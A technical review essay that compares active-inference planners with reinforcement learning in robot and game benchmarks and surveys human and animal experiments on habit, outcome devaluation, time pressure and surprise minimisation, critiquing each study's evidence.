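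Diffusion models can do much better than 24.4% on other tasks. Li, Jafari and Matta (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, trained four types of model to push a simulated ball around an obstacle on a tilted board, using 216 successful demonstrations and 65,195 short variations on them. The diffusion model succeeded in 81 of 90 episodes. A conditional variational autoencoder, which generates behaviour from a latent $z$ as the maze robots do, succeeded in 49, but was ten times faster, at 5.6 milliseconds per action. Accurate prediction did not guarantee good control, since the autoencoder's error in predicting the ball's position six steps ahead was 15.3 mm, close to the diffusion model's 14.3 mm.

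Li and colleagues designed the benchmark for active inference, but their control test did not use expected free energy or any other search. The models received the goal and the true tilt of the board as inputs, and the pusher directly carried out the movements they proposed. When the diffusion model received the wrong tilt, its success rate fell by 80 percentage points.

Fujii and Murata also tested curiosity. They closed the lid of the pot, so the robot could not know whether there was a red ball inside, and compared the scores of two movements: moving the blue ball as requested, and opening the lid. The robot moved the ball when the weight on the goal was 100 and opened the lid when the weight was 0.0001. Fujii and Murata chose these weights by hand and did not test whether opening the lid helped the robot achieve anything.

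It is also uncertain whether such planners estimate information gain well, because they have to estimate it for predicted futures. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) reports that a world model can represent uncertainty accurately when it has a real observation but lose that signal when it predicts what comes next.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), a growing number of studies show that active inference can solve standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as classical algorithms. But the agents being compared usually differ in both their world models and their objectives, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a result.

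*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent from the company VERSES that learns simple video games from pixels. The agent uses a statistical model, instead of a neural network, to divide the image into objects and learn how they move and collide. It chooses actions by expected free energy, with predicted reward in place of a desired observation, and has no habitual prior. The paper compares it with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner with a neural world model, and BBF, which has no world model. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

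| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

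AXIOM did worse than both rivals in Cross and Drive, although the VERSES researchers write that it did at least as well as both in every game. Its large leads in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are impressive for so little practice. They come from the object-based model rather than from curiosity, since AXIOM earned more reward without the information term in eight of the ten games. Without that term, it plans by predicted reward alone and is in effect a model-based reinforcement learner.

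AXIOM took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step for learning and planning together, compared with about 1,040 for DreamerV3 and 135 for BBF. The test suited AXIOM's assumptions because its designers built the games from single-coloured objects. With more practice, BBF and DreamerV3 improved in the games where they had scored no better than chance.

*Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) compares two controllers that use the same type of world model and differ only in their objective. The active inference agent minimised expected free energy, while a standard model-predictive controller minimised the squared distance between the predicted position and the target. Each had to steer a simulated robot to a target position while learning how the robot moved, in a single trial of 10,000 steps. The standard controller arrived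 sooner but had trouble stopping exactly on the target. The active inference agent made small movements until it had learned their effects, and it arrived later but ended up closer to the target.

Kouw and colleagues interpret the small movements as a form of caution, but the information bonus is probably not the cause. If the predicted position has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in one dimension, and the target is $m$, the expected squared distance is

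$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-m)^2\big]=(\mu-m)^2+\sigma^2$$

Expected free energy includes both parts, while the standard controller counted only $(\mu-m)^2$. With the settings used, the penalty on $\sigma^2$ is at least about 1,000 times as steep as the bonus for information, so the agent mostly avoids movements with uncertain results. A reward maximiser penalised for the expected squared distance would be cautious too. The experiment also does not test the effect of habit, because the agent's prior over movements is fixed and so wide that it changes a movement's score by at most a millionth.

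Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, report beating the best previous methods on three household tasks from the Habitat benchmark. In one task, a simulated robot has to take a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge and put both on a table. Each level of their system minimises variational free energy, and the action chosen at one level becomes the preference of the level below. The system needs no offline training, whereas earlier methods learned skills such as grasping by reinforcement learning. But Pezzato and colleagues supplied much of the necessary knowledge, including equations for how the robot's base and arm move and a standard route-finding algorithm.

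Planning towards a goal can also compete with reinforcement learning without using free energy. *Slot-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that, like AXIOM, represents a scene as separate objects. It matched DreamerV3 on Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and outperformed every method it was compared with on a second set, robosuite. A planner with a less structured world model failed completely on the longer tasks, even with more candidate plans and more rounds of search.

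### Turning a slow planner into a habit

Lu and colleagues avoided time-consuming search with Habi, which uses the complexity term to turn a slow model into a fast habit. After training, the agent draws five values of $z$ from the prior, turns each into an action, and takes the action that a critic rates highest. The agent doesn't minimise free energy when it acts, and it has no desired observation.

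Lu and colleagues tested Habi on 18 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection in which agents learn only from recorded data. Some of the slow models were diffusion planners, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps to generate a whole future trajectory. The scores below are averages over 500 episodes per task, and the habit's scores are also averaged over five training runs. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. Speeds are in decisions per second on a laptop processor.

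| Tasks | Slow model | Score: slow model | Score: habit | Speed: slow model | Speed: habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping (9) | DQL | 90.5 | 89.2 | 197 | 1,330 |
| Mazes for a four-legged robot (4) | DQL | 80.5 | 80.3 | 199 | 908 |
| Kitchen tasks for a robot arm (2) | Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 386 |
| Mazes for a moving point (3) | Diffusion Veteran | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,533 |

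Habi's habits score nearly as well as the slow models on average, although on one hopping task the score fell from 111.4 to 92.4. They are 143 times as fast as the slow models in the kitchen and 547 times as fast in the simple mazes, but only about five to seven times as fast in the other tasks. The slow model in those other tasks, DQL, generates one action at a time and doesn't plan ahead, so Habi turned planning into habit in only 5 of the 18 tasks.

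Lu and colleagues also trained a network to copy the slow model's actions directly. Its average scores for the groups of tasks, in the order of the table, were 85.0, 61.0, 67.0 and 159.9. Habi without its critic averaged 87.5, 65.4, 80.4 and 161.3. Lu and colleagues conclude that Habi beats direct copying on every task even without the critic, but in their results it does worse on five tasks, including one of the larger mazes, where it scored 3.8 and the direct copy scored 72.0. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the complexity term, because the direct copy also lacks a latent variable and a posterior.

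### Varying the pull of habit

Most of these systems controlled real hardware, learned from little data or acted quickly, but few can show whether a planner benefits from a penalty for departing from habit.

| System | What determines the action | Learned habitual prior | Penalty for departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-GLean | free energy with a desired goal code | yes | yes, never varied |
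| Fujii and Murata | expected free energy with a goal image | no, but a set of 64 learned movements | none |
| *AXIOM* | expected free energy with predicted reward | no | none |
| Kouw and colleagues | expected free energy with a target position | no, a fixed prior | negligible |
| Pezzato and colleagues | variational free energy with preferences from the level above | no | none |
| Li and colleagues | the model's own proposals | yes, with the goal as input | none, since there is no search |
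| Lu and colleagues | a critic's rating of sampled habits | yes | none when acting |

Lu and colleagues did vary the complexity weight during training. Weights that were too small or too large lowered the scores, especially in the kitchen and the mazes for the four-legged robot. But only the complexity term trains the prior, as in the 2024 maze robot, so a habit learned with too little of it is bound to be poor. The lower scores therefore don't show whether the term improves a search.

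*Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (2026) describes a robot that changes the strength of its prior while interacting with a person. The robot uses the same type of recurrent network as GLean and switches between preset strengths according to how well it has recently reconstructed its observations. The strength affected both the robot's predictions and its physical interaction with the person. A good fit to recent observations did not ensure good predictions of later ones. In this experiment, however, $z$ had to explain observations rather than lead to a goal.

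The most informative data come from a test that Lu and colleagues ran for another purpose, to decide how many actions the critic should choose from. The best of $N$ samples from a habit follows a distribution whose divergence from the habit is

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

provided that no two samples get the same rating. More candidates therefore let the agent depart further from habit. The table gives the scores for two of the mazes for the four-legged robot.

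| Candidates | Divergence from habit (nats) | Score in the large maze | Score in the medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.8 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 42.3 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 65.2 | 88.8 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 72.9 | 78.8 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 71.3 | 64.7 |

In the large maze, the habit alone almost always fails, and departing from it helps a great deal. In the medium maze, the habit is already good, and large departures do harm, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates. No single limit on departures from habit would suit both mazes. The best divergence for the maze robots could be quite different, because they use a goal picture instead of a critic's rating, but a planner whose world model makes similar mistakes would face the same trade-off.

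## Experiments on people and animals

If the 2024 maze robots had trained long enough on an exit, they kept heading for it after it lost its reward. The simulation imitates an experiment that psychologists first ran on rats. Results have differed between rats and people, which is a problem for any theory in which practice steadily strengthens a habitual prior.

### Rats and devalued food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made the rats dislike the pellets by inducing illness after the rats ate them. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* why the pellets were withheld. If pellets still came, a rat could learn to stop pressing from the new, unpleasant experience. Without pellets, it will press less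 only if it knows that pressing brings them and that it no longer wants them.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers. When Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats for much longer, the rats kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food. Psychologists call this persistence a habit, and the procedure, outcome devaluation, has become the standard test for habits.

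Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. Rats that can choose between two responses during training stay sensitive to devaluation. Rats also stay sensitive more often when their reward depends on how many times they press than when it depends on how much time has passed. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes animals rewarded for the number of presses that, after at least 100 sessions, still pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* traces one apparent effect of overtraining to the rats' experience with the food. The overtrained rats kept working when they were full, more because they had eaten the pellets many more times while hungry than because they had pressed the lever more. They may have persisted because they still valued the pellets, which would make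 their pressing goal-directed.

### One success and many failures with people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) adapted the test for people lying in a brain scanner. A pattern on the screen showed which key to press, and about every ten seconds a press earned a sweet or a salty snack. After one or three days of training, each person ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed, then repeated the task without rewards. People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those who had trained for three days were less sensitive to its loss of appeal.

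This was the only published demonstration in people when de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to find the same effect. Two closely replicated Tricomi's experiment, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. In a third, 74 students learned to press pedals to avoid electric shocks, with either 6 or 99 training trials. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, both groups stopped responding to the warning for that wrist about equally well. The amount of training also had no apparent effect in a version with loud noises, or in a task where 43 people pressed keys for outcomes that later became worthless.

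Larger studies followed. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues reported a preregistered replication by four laboratories. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues describe another attempt by Gera's group, which was done in a scanner, as the original study was. They also report their own attempt, which used money instead of snacks.

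| Study | People | Reward | Did three days of training make people less sensitive to devaluation than one day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | 31 | snacks | yes |
| de Wit and colleagues, New York | 64 | snacks | no |
| de Wit and colleagues, Amsterdam | 51 | snacks | no |
| Pool and colleagues | over 300 | snacks | no |
| Gera and colleagues | 123 | snacks | no |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 107 | money | no |

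A small effect may still exist. When Pool and colleagues combined their results with those of Tricomi and de Wit, people adjusted to devaluation slightly more after short training (effect size 0.54) than after long training (0.41). The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The original finding may also have a mundane explanation, which de Wit and colleagues learned from Tricomi. In the 2009 experiment, people were told only on the first day that they needn't press for food they didn't want. This instruction was fresher in mind for the one-day group, who took the test that day, than for the three-day group, who took it two days later.

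### Instant habits or snacks people still want

Pool and colleagues noticed that most people in both groups hardly changed how much they pressed after devaluation. They suggest that one day of the task is enough to form a habit, so further training adds little. In an exploratory analysis, people with little anxiety and worry pressed out of habit only after long training, whereas those with more did so from the start.

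Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat the winnings immediately, so a person who was full might reasonably keep earning chocolate for later. In their own experiment, they therefore made the devalued outcome cost people money. About two thirds of participants now clearly adjusted their behaviour, including 31 of 55 after one day of training and 40 of 52 after three days, although overtraining should have made adjustment less common. The people who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, as in the data of Pool and Gera.

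The ratings only partly support this explanation. The correlation between how well devaluation worked and how much people adjusted was 0.32 in the new experiment and between 0.20 and 0.28 in the older ones, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The switch to money also doesn't show that the earlier persistence was deliberate, because if a habit is a prior that a strong enough goal can override, a fine should break habits that fullness would not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found no sign that stress made people act more out of habit.

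Changing the test has not helped much. Instead of devaluing the reward, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* changed the task so that pressing made the reward less likely rather than more. In three preregistered experiments, people with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as those with less. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* does report success, and attributes earlier failures to unfamiliar laboratories and to training packed into too few days. Everyday habits do take longer to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people needed 66 days on average, and anywhere from 18 to 254.

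### Less time to respond

People in these experiments might form habits but override them, because they have time to think before they press. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by taking away that time. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes how people learned which of four keys went with each of four symbols. They either practised for 4,000 trials over four days or stopped after about 40 trials, when they knew the keys. Then two of the symbols swapped keys.

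With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement about as quickly after long practice as after short practice, so by the usual standard long practice had not formed a habit. Hardwick and colleagues then had them respond in time with the last of four tones and varied how long before that tone the symbol appeared. People with long practice often pressed the old key when they had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but almost always pressed the new one when they had more time.

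The researchers explain this with a model in which the brain prepares the habitual response first and replaces it when the goal-directed one is ready. A habit can therefore exist without ever showing in behaviour. After 20 days of practice, a second group made even more habitual errors under time pressure, but the model could account for them without assuming a stronger habit. The old response was ready sooner, so there was a longer period in which people could make it by mistake.

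*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* found a similar pattern in 2025 while still comparing different amounts of training. People switched between two sets of learned responses. When they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, those with more practice on one set were more biased towards it. This difference had largely gone when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. Tiredness or poor planning would probably have affected slow responses as well, so neither is a likely explanation.

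In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure also exposes habits after devaluation. They gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all. In the test, 28 people had to swap two of the responses, and 29 had to withhold responses that led to an outcome they no longer wanted. Both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

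The swapping group behaved like Hardwick's participants. Their habitual errors fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. In the devaluation group, presses for the unwanted outcome rose slightly with more time, contrary to the prediction. But when people had little time to prepare, they also failed to press for the outcome they still wanted on about 21% of trials. Because not pressing counted as a success on devalued trials, people who were too slow to decide could appear to have held back deliberately.

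To correct for this, Rafei and colleagues subtracted the rate of pressing for the devalued outcome from the rate for the valued one, and subtracted the result from 1. This habit score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 with more time, compared with a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 in the swapping task. The devaluation group's accuracy in remembering which outcome belonged to which picture also dropped from 93% to 79% over the week, so some of their apparent habits were probably failures of memory. The experiment had no group with short training, so it can't show how much practice contributed to the errors in either task.

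A planner that searches for a $z$ would behave much like Hardwick's subjects if it started from the habitual prior and had to act before the search finished. Any system that can look up a practised response faster than it can work out a new one would produce the same result, whether or not it minimises free energy.

### Habit as a prior over actions

Several models describe habit as a prior, but they differ in what the prior covers and how practice changes it. *Active inference and learning* treats a habit as one of the plans an agent considers. The other plans are fixed sequences of actions, while the habit prescribes the next step from the current state, whatever the time or context. The agent observes its own goal-directed behaviour and counts how often one state follows another. If those transitions are regular enough, the habit becomes a good explanation of what the agent does, and the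 agent starts to select it. The model therefore predicts habits only where the same response to a situation keeps working. The paper illustrates this with simulations of maze foraging, reversal learning and devaluation.

Schwöbel, Marković and Kiebel (2019), in *An Active Inference Perspective on Habit Learning*, place the prior over all the action sequences $\pi$, and let goals reweight it:

$$q(\pi)\;\propto\;p(\pi)\,e^{-F(\pi)}$$

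Here $F(\pi)$ is low for sequences that serve the agent's goals. The prior $p(\pi)$ grows with the number of times the agent has chosen $\pi$ before, whether or not those choices served its goals. This count starts above zero for every sequence, and its starting value determines how quickly the agent forms habits.

Suppose an agent has chosen left 30 times and never chosen right, and its goal now favours right by 4 to 1. If it started with one imaginary choice of each, the prior favours left by 31 to 1, and the agent goes right 11% of the time. If it started with 100 of each, the prior favours left by only 130 to 100, and the agent goes right 75% of the time.

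In simulations with two slot machines, the agent with habits earned more than one without them while the better machine stayed the same, because the habit made its choices less erratic. It also coped with a sudden reversal, because it recognised the change as a new context with its own habit. When the odds changed gradually, no single loss was surprising enough to signal a new context, so the agent stayed with the wrong machine for too long. *Balancing control* developed this model further in 2021.

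In the New York replication by de Wit and colleagues, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times and the three-day group about 8,600 times. If the agent built its prior from repetitions, counting every press as one, and started with one imaginary choice each of pressing and not pressing, the first day would add about 7.5 to the logarithm of the prior odds, and the other two days only 1.5. The model could therefore explain why extra days make little difference, but it would also predict a very strong habit after one day, whereas both groups cut back on the food they had just filled up on. Starting with 1,000 imaginary choices of each makes the one-day habit much weaker, with odds of about 3 to 1, but the extra days then matter more, raising the odds to nearly 10 to 1. The replications are a weak test of the model because it can accommodate either result with a suitable starting number and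 strength of goal.

The evidence for the effect of repetition itself is better. Nebe, Giesen and colleagues had 220 people practise a choice task on five consecutive days. The more often people had chosen an option in training, the more likely they were to choose it in the final test, and the faster they did so. This matches the model's prediction, provided people had not simply learned to prefer the options they chose often. A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe supports the contextual part of the model. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

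Schwöbel and Kiebel have since joined experiments that measure habit and planning together. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) trained 60 people on sequences of key presses, then gave them goals that either agreed or conflicted with the practised sequence. This design is a harder test of a habit model than devaluation, because the model must predict both how much the habit helps when it agrees with the goal and how much it hurts when it doesn't.

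### Dopamine and unusual movements

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, comes closest to the maze robot. In his model, an animal first works out how much reward it should aim for, given how hungry it is. It then treats this reward as if it had been obtained and infers the action $a$ that would explain it in situation $s$:

$$P(a\mid R,s)\;\propto\;P(R\mid a,s)\,P(a\mid s)$$

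The habit system supplies the prior $P(a\mid s)$, and the goal-directed system supplies the probability of the reward $R$ given the action. Each has more influence the more certain it is.

In a simple example, a rat has learned to press a lever with intensity 2 because that brings a reward of 2. When the rat is full, it aims for a reward of 0, which calls for no pressing. If the two systems are equally certain, the rat presses with intensity 1. If practice cuts the variance of the habit to a quarter of its earlier value, the rat presses with intensity 1.6. The model reproduces the classic effect of overtraining in rats but, like the other models, needs some further explanation for the results in people.

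Its more distinctive prediction concerns dopamine. According to the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Bogacz proposes that those in the habit system signal the difference between the action the animal chooses and the one it would normally take. They should therefore respond to an unusual movement even when the reward is exactly as expected, and this signal should train the habit system to choose the same actions as the goal-directed system.

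Many dopamine neurons respond to movement, and people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost dopamine neurons, have difficulty starting voluntary movements. The standard theory doesn't explain either fact well. But Bogacz built his model to account for such findings, so they support it less than a confirmed new prediction would. A more direct test would be to record from these neurons while a trained animal makes familiar and unfamiliar movements for the same reward.

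### Surprise against value

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked whether people try to match a distribution of preferred outcomes or to maximise value. Twenty hungry people chose between two lotteries at a time. Each lottery listed one or more snacks, and the winner would get one of them at random.

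An agent that minimises the divergence from its preferences scores a lottery by its expected utility plus its entropy. For $n$ equally likely snacks, the entropy is $\ln n$. A single snack with a utility of 1 scores 1, while a lottery over three equally likely snacks, each with a utility of 0.8, scores about 1.9. The agent therefore chooses the lottery, although a utility maximiser would choose the single snack.

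People's choices depended on both utility and entropy. A statistical comparison strongly favoured a model that included entropy over one with only utility and risk. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours and saw one colour from the set they picked. They too preferred larger sets, even though a coloured square on a screen has no obvious value.

When the theories predicted different choices, people chose as surprise minimisation predicted 75% of the time. This result looks the most impressive, but the researchers identified these trials using models already fitted to the same people's choices, which favours the model that fits better overall. A test on new choices would have been fairer.

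Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference for larger sets as keeping one's options open, but the people in this experiment had no later choice to make because chance picked the snack. They may have liked variety, or thought that a longer list looked like a better offer. An economist could add a bonus of $\ln n$ for variety to the utility of each lottery and predict the same choices. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes surprise minimisation as compatible with utility maximisation and an extension of it.

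The experiment also says little about a planner with a fixed desired observation, whose objective has no entropy bonus of this kind.

Later work uses "surprise" for different mechanisms. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes that any surprise, good or bad, makes a reward worth less. If so, people should avoid options with unpredictable results, whereas Schwartenbeck's subjects preferred them. The two proposals aren't strictly contradictory, because Schwartenbeck's concerns choices between described lotteries and Sumiya and Katahira's concerns learning from results. But the claim that people minimise surprise can lead to different predictions, depending on the mechanism.

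*Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* studies people who make two decisions at once and have to work out which result came from which decision. Its model chooses the assignment that makes the results least surprising. The four models it was compared with could not infer the assignment. A better fit than theirs would be evidence that people make this inference, but would not show that they pursue low surprise instead of reward.

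### Working memory and the cost of leaving a habit

A brain may penalise departures from habit because working out an alternative uses limited resources, such as working memory. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Unlocking the Mind's Decision-Making Engine* (2025) describes research led by Li Hai that adds a memory limit to a model of sequential choice. The new model outperformed an older one without the limit, and the researchers conclude that available working memory affects the balance between habit and planning. In *When models matter* (2025), Held, Lesage and colleagues studied how the demands of the environment also affect this balance.

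Both studies define habit as model-free learning, which means repeating previously rewarded actions without predicting their consequences. This may be the wrong measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues point to studies in which people who planned more were more sensitive to devaluation, while the strength of their model-free learning made no difference to their sensitivity. The working-memory result is therefore better evidence that planning takes mental effort than that habits are strong.

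Devaluation experiments have trouble separating the same two things. A person who keeps pressing for an unwanted snack may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. The planner's formula shows why one test can't distinguish them. Let $H$ be the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the habitual action, and let $\Delta$ be how much better the alternative serves the goal. The logarithm of the odds that the person follows the habit is then

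$$H-\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 and the person follows the habit 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. This could reflect a strong habit with the normal difficulty of departing from it ($H=3$, $\beta=1$), or a weaker habit that is harder to depart from ($H=2$, $\beta=2$). Raising $\Delta$ to 4 would distinguish the two, because the person would then follow the habit 27% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. An experiment that devalues an outcome by several different amounts could therefore estimate both $H$ and $\beta$. If departing from a habit is hard because it uses working memory, a distracting task should raise $\beta$ and leave $H$ unchanged, while practice should mainly raise $H$.

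People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for an outcome after it has been devalued. Researchers first took this as a sign of excessive habits, but de Wit and colleagues note that in one study persistence was associated with poor knowledge of which action led to which outcome, and was unrelated to how well patients had learned the responses. In the formula, such patients would have an ordinary $H$ and a poor estimate of $\Delta$.

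### The same choices from maximising reward

Piray and Daw's linear reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty, gives the same rule for choosing a single action as the model of Schwöbel and colleagues. Its default policy corresponds to the habitual prior, and the action's value divided by the penalty's weight corresponds to $-F$. If the habitual odds are 9 to 1 for left, but $-F$ or its counterpart is 2 units higher for right, the probability of going left is 55% in both models.

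Linear reinforcement learning also fits the human devaluation results at least as well. Because the agent can reuse its stored map, it should respond to devaluation at once, apart from its usual mild bias towards the default. De Wit and colleagues found roughly this in all five experiments. People pressed less for what they no longer wanted, though they didn't stop entirely, and extra training didn't increase this remaining pressing. But Piray and Daw's theory doesn't require the default to come from practice, so it makes no firm prediction about overtraining either.

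When a model with a habitual prior fits choices better than one that only maximises reward, that is evidence that departing from the habit carries a penalty. It can't show that the brain arrives at this penalty by minimising free energy. Finding the dopamine signal that Bogacz predicts wouldn't settle this either, because a reward maximiser with the same penalty would also need to measure how far an action departs from its default.

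The theories predict different choices when success depends on luck. An experimenter could give people the same choice as the maze robots, between a habitual door that is usually shut and a detour that always works. A planner that assumes it will be lucky would choose the door, whereas a reward maximiser would take the detour if the reward were large enough to outweigh the habit. People might also choose the door because they overestimate how often it opens, so the experimenter would have to ask them for that estimate beforehand.
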